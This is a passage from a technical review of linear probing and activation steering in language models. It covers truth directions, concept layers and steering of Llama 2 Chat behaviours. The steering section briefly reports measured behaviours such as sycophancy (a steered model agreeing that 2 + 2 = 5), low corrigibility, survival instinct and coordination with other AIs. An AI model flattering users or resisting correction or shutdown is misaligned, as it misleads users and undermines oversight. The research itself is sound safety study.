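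In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. By layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like how closely a city and a country are associated, and only later whether the statement is true.

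Two coordinates are enough to reproduce all three stages. Let a be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

| Statement | a | t |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | +1 | −1 |

If the model represents only a, the true statements are on the right in one set and on the left in the other, so no single threshold on a works for both. Adding a coordinate for the word "not" doesn't help, because a statement is true when either the city and country belong together or the statement contains "not", but not both. This is the same exclusive or that made black and white discs inseparable in Othello-GPT.

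Once the model represents t as strongly as a, the plain statements separate along (1, 1) and the negated ones along (−1, 1), at right angles to each other. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction (1, 1) and gives every negated statement a score of zero. Training on both sets lets the probe use t alone and classify all four statements correctly. As t grows relative to a, the angle between the two directions shrinks.

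True and false city statements can therefore be linearly separable at a layer where truth in general is not. Model size also matters. In plots of the number comparisons, statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty" in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements were separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70-billion-parameter model, they were separated along the same direction for both.

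### Transfer from one set to another

A probe that detects truth rather than a quirk of a template should also work on statements about other topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the rest. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95 per cent accurate on the Spanish translations. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer, as the coordinates above would suggest. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

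Garg, who compared probes of Othello-GPT with what can be predicted from the list of moves, ran a similar check here by training classifiers only on the short runs of letters and words in each statement. Within a single set, these classifiers were near chance for most topics but 97 to 99 per cent accurate on the number comparisons. The wording of those comparisons nearly determines the answer, since a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A probe's accuracy on those sets alone is therefore weak evidence about the model.

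The probes' transfer between datasets is much harder to explain by wording. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, a text classifier scored 49 per cent and the probes 97 per cent, closing about 94 per cent of the gap between the text classifier's score and perfect accuracy. When trained on city statements and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 50 per cent and the probes 96 to 99 per cent. The case for a general truth direction rests on these transfer results, but they all use activations from one chosen depth per model, so they don't show how accuracy changes from layer to layer.

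*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests that models learn to compute truth because it helps them predict later text. It trains a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorises individual facts within a few steps, and much later learns to separate true from false, which improves its predictions of the text that follows. On this account, representing truth at a full stop is useful for predicting many later tokens, even when truth is irrelevant to the very next word.

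### Making a false statement count as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions that their probes found. They showed it two labelled translations and then an unlabelled one, such as a false claim about the Spanish word for "meat". They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it from those at the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For false statements, an effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it labelled them "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements.

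| Training statements | How they found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
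| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Logistic regression and the difference of means classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model, adding the difference-of-means vector had several times the effect. Logistic regression fits the best boundary, so if another feature overlaps with truth, its direction tilts away from that feature. This tilt, which the difference of means lacks, improves classification but gives a worse vector to add.

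Across training sets, too, higher accuracy did not always mean a stronger effect. Probes trained on both number comparisons classified the translations more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of means from both comparisons had a much weaker effect (0.26 against 0.71 for turning false into true). Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. They were also surprised that the difference between likely and unlikely text worked fairly well, at 0.70, although a probe along it classified truth poorly. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation set, which may be the reason.

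The experiment shifted all the influential activations at the end of the statement together, across several layers, so it shows that the model uses these directions but not which layer is best for steering.

### Four concepts in Gemma-2-2B

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, followed four concepts through the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. For truthfulness they pooled three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, for toxicity they used toxic sentences paired with polite versions of the same content, and for sentiment they used film reviews. For "reasoning" they compared questions that require several facts with questions that require one. At each layer they computed the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token, using up to 10,000 examples per concept, and measured how far activations lie along that direction.

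Each concept is summarised by its "belief point", the layer at which the average score of the positive examples (the toxic sentences, say) rises most steeply. The probe's accuracy at that layer must also be within a few points of its best.

| Concept | Belief point in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Accuracy there (%) | Belief point in Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
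| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2 | 1 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6 | 9 | 76.5 |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1 | 15 | 63.0 |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0 | 14 | 90.9 |

In Gemma, truthfulness and reasoning consolidate in the middle layers, and sentiment and toxicity in the late layers. In the smaller Llama model, probe accuracy for truthfulness is so close to chance that the belief point for this concept means little.

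Probes can detect a concept in layers before its belief point. They detect toxicity from the early layers of both models, and Palit and colleagues traced much of the toxicity score in Gemma to first-layer features that respond to slurs, expletives and insults about intelligence. They defined the belief point by the steepest rise in accuracy rather than the highest accuracy because they wanted the layer where the model is still building the concept.

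The steepest rise is also biased. The score is the length of the activation's component along the concept direction, so it rises whenever activations grow with depth, as they did in LLaVA, even if separability stays the same. This growth could explain part of the gap between truthfulness at layer 14 and toxicity at layer 22. Dividing each score by the typical size of the activations, or by the spread within each class, would be a simple check.

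In the reasoning curve, the oddest of the four, the average score of multi-step questions fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14, then recovered at layer 15. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model temporarily shifts towards plain factual recall while it connects the facts. But the curve shows only the multi-step questions. If the scores of single-fact questions fell at the same time, the two classes would be no harder to tell apart. The probe may also respond partly to the form of the question. One feature contributed to the score in 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts, and it responds to either-or phrases such as "formal or casual".

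Palit and colleagues then tested whether the computations behind a probe's score also produce the model's next word. They replaced the MLPs with an approximation built from separate features and removed some of these features at the belief point. Removing those that contributed only to the toxicity score cut it from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed it every time but barely changed the toxicity score. For truthfulness, removing the probe's own features changed the next word in 25 per cent of cases. Continuing a sentence does not require reporting whether it is toxic, so the toxicity result might differ if the prompt asked about toxicity.

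### Sentiment in middle and late layers

Sentiment consolidates at layer 21 of 26 in Gemma, but *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a peak near the middle of the models it covers. Both studies took their film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so the reviews are unlikely to explain the difference.

Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction at each layer using short invented reviews that called a film "incredible" or "horrible". They then used activation patching on pairs of real reviews, one positive and one negative. They ran the model on one review and replaced its activations' component along the sentiment direction with the component from the other review. This changed the model's preference between "good" and "bad" most when they found and patched the direction at a layer near the middle.

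Their peak therefore reflects transfer and use, which a probe score in Gemma does not measure. The direction came from a handful of invented sentences and had to work on real ones, and a patch only counts if later layers act on it. A patch in a late layer may come after the model has already moved the sentiment to where it chooses its answer. Palit and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of review and did not require any effect on the output. The two results don't contradict each other, though the models also differ and nobody has run both measurements on the same one.

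Sentiment directions lost much of their effect when transferred from invented reviews to real ones. In Pythia-1.4B, a difference-of-means direction at its best layer reversed the model's preference in 82 per cent of invented reviews but only 17 per cent of real ones. A direction that Tigges and colleagues trained specifically to change the output reversed the preference in 100 per cent of invented reviews and 54 per cent of real ones.

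The term "sentiment" also covers several properties that become readable at different depths, with the sentiment of single words appearing several layers before that of phrases. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a probe's direction already distinguishes positive words from negative ones. Among the tokens with the highest and lowest scores along this direction, the probe's classifications matched GPT-4's labels 89 per cent of the time. At that layer, "doubt" scores as negative even in "Don't doubt it", but by layer 10 of 12 the score had reversed in all 27 such negated examples.

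Whether a probe can detect a concept also depends on the token it reads. Tigges and colleagues found that models gather information about sentiment at punctuation and neutral nouns, as Llama 2 does with truth at the full stop. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews by 76 per cent, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36 per cent. A probe at the last token, like the one used on Gemma, detects sentiment only after attention has moved it to that token.

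*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Di Palma and colleagues that used linear probes to decode sentiment across the layers of LLaMA models of several sizes. It also questions whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment, and compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to find out how the direction varies with word usage.

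### Concepts that level off

For many concepts, probe accuracy rises with depth and then stays flat, without a real peak. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 and Pythia models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. At each layer they trained a linear function of the activation to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. These quantities are continuous, but a linear function that predicts latitude accurately also separates north from south with a flat boundary.

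The predictions improved smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, similarly across datasets. At 60 per cent of the way through the largest Llama 2, the linear function explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, 36 per cent for places in New York City, and 84 per cent of the variation in historical figures' years of death. Small neural networks trained on the same activations did hardly any better, and sometimes worse, so a linear function could use most of the stored information.

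Some of the probes' accuracy in locating places comes from the place names. Garg found that short letter sequences in a name explained 61 per cent of the variation in location for world places and 46 per cent for places in the United States. The probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of what was left. For New York, the letters alone explained about 33 per cent, so the probe's 36 per cent is no evidence that the model has a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the probe might only be matching each country to a stored position. When they left a country out of the training data, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe roughly preserved where the missing country lay relative to others but got its absolute position wrong.

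It makes sense that facts about a name become more linearly separable through the first half of the layers. The model has to combine the name's tokens and retrieve the associated facts, and doing this early is useful because any question might follow. After that, nothing forces the model to remove the information, even if later layers don't use it.

The plateau can also begin much earlier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained probes on four models to classify 1,128 questions by their level in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. They recorded the first layer at which accuracy reached 90 per cent; random guessing would give about 17 per cent.

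| Model | Layers | First layer with 90 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 11 |

Accuracy then stayed high through the remaining layers. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, though some were between "apply" and "create", both of which often begin with an instruction.

Wording explains much of this early success. Questions that test recall often start with "define" or "list", and questions that test evaluation with "justify". A classifier based only on word counts reached 73 per cent, so a probe that reaches 90 per cent achieves 63 per cent of the possible improvement over that baseline. Some of that improvement could still come from wording that word counts miss.

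Raimondi and Gabbrielli also report that the average activations for neighbouring levels move steadily further apart with depth. They take this as evidence of growing separation, but probe accuracy hardly changes over the same layers, which suggests otherwise. Activations grow with depth, and that alone would push the averages apart.

They then steered one of the models towards the "create" level. At layers 5 and 10, moderate steering produced coherent text that moved from listing facts towards interpretation. At layer 20, the same strength produced repeated words ("Also also the graph graph"). The concept is about equally separable at both depths, so separability cannot account for the difference. However, the evidence is a handful of outputs. The only quantitative result is a rise of 1 to 1.5 levels in the probe's own predictions, and adding a vector towards "create" is almost bound to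 raise those predictions.

### Separability while a model reasons in writing

All of these experiments take one activation per layer from a fixed text. When a model writes out its reasoning, the layer that best separates a concept can change from one token to the next. Chun and colleagues, who measured how few random dimensions are needed to keep two groups separable, mapped these changes for nested true-or-false expressions in Ministral 3 8B.

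When the model began working on a sub-expression, the separability of its value first rose in layers 13 to 15. By the token just before the model wrote the value, separability had risen in all layers, most sharply in the deep ones. Over the next few tokens it collapsed in the middle layers, while the early layers kept some of it. The layers that appear to separate the concept best therefore depend on where one measures, with the middle layers ahead a few tokens before the result and the deep layers ahead at the result itself.

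Separability rose again, less strongly, when the model needed the value for the next step of the calculation. To check whether this second rise only reflected the model preparing to write the value again, Chun and colleagues had it replace the working with asterisks, and the rise still appeared. They found the same pattern when the model checked descriptions of applicants against criteria such as age and income.

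The direction that separated true from false differed between sub-expressions. For the same sub-expression, it also differed between when it was solved and when it was reused. A vector computed at one step may therefore be wrong for the next, even at the same layer.

### The last layer in theory, the middle in experiments

Lee and colleagues find results like these puzzling because theories of why models develop linear structure cover only the last layer. By their reading of the experiments, separability is consistently clearest, probe error lowest and interventions most effective in intermediate layers.

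Specifying the concept and the token resolves much of the puzzle. The theory concerns the next word, while most of these experiments concern something else. After the full stop in "The city of Denver is in Vietnam.", the next token will probably begin a new sentence, and predicting it does not particularly require the last layer to separate true from false. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, however, the prompt ended with "This statement is:", so the next word was the truth value itself. The activations that mattered at that token were those that the unembedding already converts into "true". The same model can thus represent the same fact in its middle layers at the full stop and in its late layers at the answer. In the LLaVA study, "yes" and "no" were measured at the answer position, where the theory predicts late separation.

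Some of the reported middle peaks are better described as plateaus. Accuracy for place, time and Bloom's levels rises and then stays high. Lee and colleagues list Othello-GPT among the cases where probe error is lowest at an intermediate layer, but probe accuracy hardly falls by the last layer. Marks and Tegmark got stable plots across a wide band of layers and did not measure how much worse the last layer is.

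The decline towards the last layers is clearer in the effects of interventions, as with sentiment in Pythia and disc colours in Othello-GPT. Late edits probably had less effect there because the model had already used the concept, so the concept could still be linearly separable in those layers.

There is still good evidence that the last layer is often the worse one to use. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Oscar Skean and co-workers compared all the layers of several kinds of model, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the non-transformer Mamba. They used each layer's activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, which involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones or ranking them by relevance. Intermediate layers consistently beat the last layer across architectures and tasks. Drawing on measures of information, geometry and stability under small changes to the input, they argue that the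 middle layers best balance keeping what matters in a text with discarding incidental detail, while the last layers specialise in predicting tokens.

This accounts well for tasks that depend on the meaning of a whole text. But if specialisation removed such information in general, probes for place and time should get worse in the late layers, and they mostly don't. The results may differ because grouping and ranking depend on distances between activations. In the toy dataset with two large unrelated axes, distances contain almost no information about the classes, yet a probe separates them almost perfectly. A last layer that adds a lot of variation about the next word could make distances less informative in the same way and leave every concept as separable as before. Scores on grouping and ranking tasks therefore may not reflect linear separability. A general advantage for the middle layers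 also doesn't explain why truthfulness and toxicity should consolidate eight layers apart in Gemma, if that gap is real.

Lee and colleagues make the more basic objection that better representations need not be linear. A middle layer could hold more useful information about a text than the last layer and still arrange it along curves, as models do with the days of the week. They list the relationship between depth and linearity as an open problem. The best lead they cite concerns which concepts become linear, not the depth at which they do. Jack Merullo and co-workers found that a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive, and that such maps tend to exist for pairs that often occur together in the training text. It is unknown whether frequency also affects the depth at which a relation becomes linear.

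## Behaviours in Llama 2 Chat and the best layers for steering

Some concepts describe a whole answer rather than its next word. A chatbot may refuse a request, for example, or tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered seven such behaviours in two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, one layer at a time. Steering had the largest effect between 35 and 41 per cent of the way through the models, at or slightly after the depth where PCA plots first separated the behaviours. (The first author, Nina Rimsky, also publishes as Nina Panickssery.)

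Llama 2 Chat is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on human ratings of its answers. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and the 13-billion-parameter model has 40.

### How contrastive activation addition works

The method starts with multiple-choice questions that have two options, one of which shows the behaviour. In one question for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the model chooses between consenting (A) and not consenting (B) to a change that would make it use more slang.

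Rimsky and colleagues turn each question into two prompts that are identical except for the last letter. One ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the other letter. They run the model on both prompts, take the activations at the answer letter, and subtract one from the other. The steering vector for layer ℓ is the average over all the questions:

s(ℓ) = average of [h(ℓ) at the matching letter − h(ℓ) at the other letter]

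Steering adds αs(ℓ) to the activation at layer ℓ for every token after the user's message. A positive strength α should encourage the behaviour and a negative one should suppress it. Each behaviour had between 290 and 1,000 questions, mostly from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic.

The two prompts in a pair share every token before the answer letter, so their activations are the same up to that point and differ only from the letter onward. *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, an earlier post by Panickssery, explains why the activation at the letter is useful. In one example, a user who says he is a Sikh asks which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agrees with. When the prompt ends with the letter of the statement he would like, Llama 2 Chat then agrees with him enthusiastically, but when it ends with the other letter, the model politely explains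 that there are other paths. The activation at the letter must therefore contain information about which kind of text comes next.

The vector comes from the answer letter, but the multiple-choice test adds it to tokens before that letter. In the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, a post by co-author Alex Turner, the researchers explain that each test prompt ended with "My answer is (" and that they added the vector to all of those tokens. Because the PCA plots and the steering test concern different tokens, the best layer may differ between them.

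### Separating a behaviour from its letter

The activations could easily separate by answer letter rather than by behaviour. "A" and "B" are different tokens with different embeddings, and their activations are already separate at the first layer in Panickssery's plots. If A were always the sycophantic option, sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would look perfectly separable at layer 1, and the steering vector would contain the difference between the two letters.

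The post recommends randomising which letter goes with which option. Let g be the part of the difference between an "A" activation and a "B" activation that is the same for every question, and let p be the share of questions in which A shows the behaviour. Those questions contribute g to the average and the rest contribute −g, so the steering vector contains

pg − (1 − p)g = (2p − 1)g

The letter difference g cancels when p is exactly one half. Random assignment typically leaves about 3 per cent of g with 1,000 questions and 6 per cent with 290. Even a small remainder could matter if g is much larger than the difference in behaviour. Panickssery found that her sycophancy vector also made models choose A over B in neutral questions, so it may still have contained some of g.

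Randomising the letters also makes the plots more informative. Rimsky and colleagues distinguish "letter clustering", which their format guarantees, from "behavioural clustering", which they treat as a sign that a dataset captures the behaviour. With random letters, an answer is sycophantic if the letter is A and option A is the sycophantic one, or if the letter is B and option B is. A linear probe cannot identify sycophantic answers when the letter and the arrangement of the options are represented only separately, because this is the same exclusive-or pattern that made black and white discs hard for linear probes to detect in Othello-GPT. The behaviour can become linearly separable only after the model has combined the letter with the option it stands for.

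### Clusters a third of the way through

Rimsky and colleagues found that behavioural clusters appear about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. In the 7B model, refusing and complying answers overlap in the PCA plot for layer 9 but form separate clusters at layer 10. The other behaviours show similarly sudden changes.

In Panickssery's post, the clusters for sycophancy appear at around layers 10 to 15 and are clearer in the chat model than in the base model. The plots of these clusters use t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together and may distort the space to do so. A straight line between two t-SNE clusters doesn't correspond to a flat boundary among the original activations, as it would in a PCA plot, so the PCA plots are better evidence of linear separability.

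The sudden change at layer 10 has at least two possible explanations. The difference between refusing and complying may already exist at layer 9 but account for too little of the total variation to show in the plot. Or attention may retrieve the text of the chosen option at about this depth, making the behaviour readable all at once. Every dataset in this format would need that retrieval, so it could also explain why such different behaviours appear at similar depths. In that case, layer 10 is where Llama 2 connects "A" or "B" to the option it stands for, and the model might represent refusal at another depth when it refuses in ordinary conversation.

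The steering vectors change at about the same depth. *Comparing representation vectors between Llama 2 base and chat* reports that vectors from before layer 8 lie close together in a PCA plot and that the representations diverge around layer 11. In the 2023 paper, vectors from neighbouring layers are the most similar, and similarity falls more slowly with the distance between layers in the second half of the model. Rimsky and colleagues suggest that the representation "converges" once the model has extracted the information that defines the behaviour.

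### Steering at each layer

To find the best layer, Rimsky and colleagues added each layer's vector at strengths of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The peaks were at similar layers for all seven behaviours.

Charts show the results for the full range of layers, and exact scores are given for layer 13. The multiple-choice score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour. For free-text answers, GPT-4 rated the behaviour from 0 to 10.

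| Behaviour (7B model, layer 13) | Multiple choice, strength −1 | Multiple choice, no steering | Multiple choice, strength 1 | Free text, strength −1 | Free text, no steering | Free text, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
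| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

(For survival instinct, the instructions to GPT-4 gave high ratings to answers that accept being shut down.)

Corrigibility responds strongly in both directions, but sycophancy does not. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers the multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.54, as intended, but adding it also lowers the score, to 0.62. The 13B model shows the same pattern at layer 13, where the score is 0.63 before steering, 0.56 after subtraction and 0.60 after addition. These sycophancy results conflict with the paper's statement that the method consistently steers all the behaviours in multiple-choice tests.

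A leftover preference for one letter could produce such a pattern. Suppose the sycophantic letter starts with a probability of 0.69 in every question, and the vector raises the logit of A by 2 relative to B. The probability of a sycophantic answer then rises to 0.94 where A is the sycophantic letter and falls to 0.23 where B is. The average is 0.59, below the starting point, and subtracting the vector gives the same average. A small real effect on sycophancy would then move the two averages apart, roughly to the observed 0.62 and 0.54. Chance may also contribute, since there are only 50 test questions.

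In free text, steering changed sycophancy in the intended direction, although the ratings stayed very low. At a strength of 2, the model generated praise for a user's idea that all cars should be green, while at −2 it generated a reply stating that it had no personal opinions and that the plan was impractical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding the vector at layer 14 of the 13B model lowered the average score from 0.60 to 0.57, and subtracting it raised the score to 0.62.

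Refusal, the paper's clearest example of sudden separation, responded well to steering in multiple choice but hardly at all in free text. A vector from a layer with clean clusters may therefore change which of two written options the model picks without much affecting the text it writes itself. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* describes a later evaluation in which the method was less effective than first reported for several behaviours. According to *Shifting Perspectives*, the tests in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also showed that steering's success depended on the dataset and fell when the wording of a prompt changed slightly.

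### Sycophancy in later layers

The first experiments in this line of work used much later layers. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* took its vectors from layers 28, 29 and 30 of the base version of Llama 2 7B. The follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, steered the chat model at layers 21 to 28 with strengths of around 50 in either direction. Steering at several of these layers clearly changed sycophancy, and at some of them the model agreed that 2 + 2 = 5. On a small dataset, steering at layers 10 to 20 had no significant effect, except at layer 15.

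This result is almost the reverse of the later one, although both concern the same behaviour in the same model. The two experiments used different test questions and steering strengths, and the earlier one used another chatbot, Claude 2, to score free-text answers. The follow-up post also found that, with vectors of equal length, later layers needed a higher strength for the same effect, as expected if activations grow with depth. But in a further test on layers 13 to 30, steering at the last three layers had no effect.

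The 2023 paper doesn't scale its vectors to equal length across layers, which compensates for some of the growth. But Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that using the same strength at every layer could still have affected which layer performed best. They tried other strengths only after choosing the layer.

The multiple-choice test also puts the last layer at a disadvantage. A vector added there favours the same letter in every question. If the sycophantic answer is A in half of the questions and B in the rest, the vector increases sycophancy in one half and reduces it in the other, however separable sycophantic answers are at that layer. To favour the sycophantic letter in every question, the vector has to be added earlier, so that later layers can combine the shift towards sycophancy with the text of the options.

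### Social bias and other behaviours

Two experiments on other models also support steering in the middle layers. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique and colleagues steered Mistral 7B Instruct, a 32-layer chatbot, away from social stereotypes. They used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions don't contain enough information to answer. In one, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider inside, and the model has to say who was driving. The unsteered model answered "David Li", and the steered model chose "Can't answer".

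The steering vectors for eight kinds of bias, including age, race and gender, each came from 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences rather than their average. For six of the eight, the vectors worked better when each prompt began with an instruction to consider the relevant bias.

Linear separability emerged at layer 13 or 14 for all eight. When Siddique and colleagues steered one layer at a time at a strength of 1, accuracy on validation questions also rose notably at layer 13, so they ran their main experiments only at layers 13 and 14. A strength of 1.6 gave the best average result, improving validation accuracy by 13.6 per cent but lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.8 per cent. On new BBQ questions, steering improved accuracy by 12.8 per cent on average, compared with 8.9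 per cent for a written instruction to avoid stereotypes and 6.2 per cent for fine-tuning.

The match between separability and steering is less exact than it looks. The classifier accompanies plots of only two principal components, so its accuracy can jump when an existing difference becomes large enough to appear in those components. The main experiments also tuned the steering strength only for layers 13 and 14, so another layer might have worked as well if its strength had been tuned too.

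*Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) covers hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 13B, and report that linear probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Of the two, only Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. The survey also cites Kim and co-workers, who studied political perspective in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna and found that both probing and steering worked best in middle layers.

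| Model | Layers | Separation | Best layer for steering | Depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | Appears about a third of the way through; at layer 10 for refusal | 13 and its neighbours | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | Appears about a third of the way through | Usually 14 or 15 | 35–38% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | Appears at layer 13 or 14 | 13 or 14 | 41–44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Probes most accurate at layer 15 | 15 | 54% |

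The best layers for steering all lie in the middle third, but the column for separation contains two different measurements. For the Llama and Mistral models, it gives the layer where the groups first separate in a plot. For Qwen, it gives the layer where probes do best, which may be well after the concept first becomes readable. Even if probing and steering worked best at the same layer, that would mean little if probe accuracy were nearly flat around layer 15, as it is in the second half of Othello-GPT. It also wouldn't imply that the same vector is best for both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in three models, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering.

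A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit for steering. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one. The signal was separable in the residual stream and the MLPs, but it was clearest in the attention heads. Steering worked best in a small number of heads in the middle layers.

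### Formed but still to be used

The usual explanation for why steering works best in the middle layers is that the model has already formed the concept there, so researchers can obtain a clean steering vector, and still has enough layers left to turn the change into different words.

In Llama 2, refusal becomes visible at layer 10, shortly before steering peaks around layer 13. There is also evidence that a vector from too early a layer would mix concepts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from agreement with something the model would accept anyway. The two are entangled in early layers and have distinct directions only in later ones, so an early vector against sycophancy would probably make the model disagree with correct statements too. Even with late vectors, Panickssery found that reducing sycophancy occasionally led to factual errors because the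 model became more disagreeable in general. Separability and steerability also develop together during training, according to *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025).

The most direct evidence that the layer of the intervention matters comes from Rimsky and colleagues, who took the vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 and added it at other layers. It still worked at many of them, and at some earlier layers it had a larger effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, just over halfway through the model. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then, so changing it no longer has the same effect. The failure of late edits in Othello-GPT supports this explanation.

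The length of the vector may account for some of this result. Activations grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller relative change at later layers. That could explain why the effect is stronger at earlier layers and declines gradually at later ones. It does not explain a steep drop within a few layers well. Such a drop is easier to understand if the model uses the concept at about that point.

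The success at earlier layers also changes the first part of the explanation. Because the residual stream can carry an early addition forward to layer 13, the model needs to have formed the concept at the layer from which researchers take the vector, but not at the layer where they add it. Researchers can't distinguish these two requirements with sweeps that take and add the vector at the same layer, like those in Llama 2 and Mistral.

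The clearest evidence against the second part would be that steering late layers works as well as steering middle layers when each layer is steered at its own best strength. The experiments at layers 21 to 28 provide some of this evidence for sycophancy in free text, but they did not compare the layers under equal conditions. Steering LLaVA's last layer provides weaker evidence, because a vector for "no" needs no further processing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which success depends on how clearly the concept can be decoded using the unembedding.

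Steering concepts that form at different depths would be another test of this explanation. If it is right, and each vector is taken and added at the same layer, steering should work best at a later layer for a concept that forms later, and should work less well overall if few layers remain. Llama 2's seven behaviours cannot test this because they peak at similar layers, possibly because they share a question format. Gemma-2-2B might be more useful, since truthfulness seems to consolidate there several layers before toxicity. If steering worked best at the same middle layer for both concepts, then the layer where a concept forms could not determine the best layer for steering it.

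## Image content in vision-language models

In LLaVA, "yes" and "no" separate late, which makes sense because the model must relate the question to the picture before it can represent the answer. By contrast, CLIP processes the picture before the language model's first layer, so a probe might detect a dog in the image tokens from the start. Experiments support this for simple properties such as an object's class, but less so for counts and positions.

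### ImageNet classes in LLaVA-Next

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 with the same main parts (CLIP, a two-layer connector and Vicuna). To represent a photograph at a given layer, they averaged the activations of all its image tokens. They then trained linear probes to sort these averages into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Probes throughout the language model did about as well as linear classifiers trained on the features of dedicated image models such as DINO. Much of this separability probably comes from CLIP.

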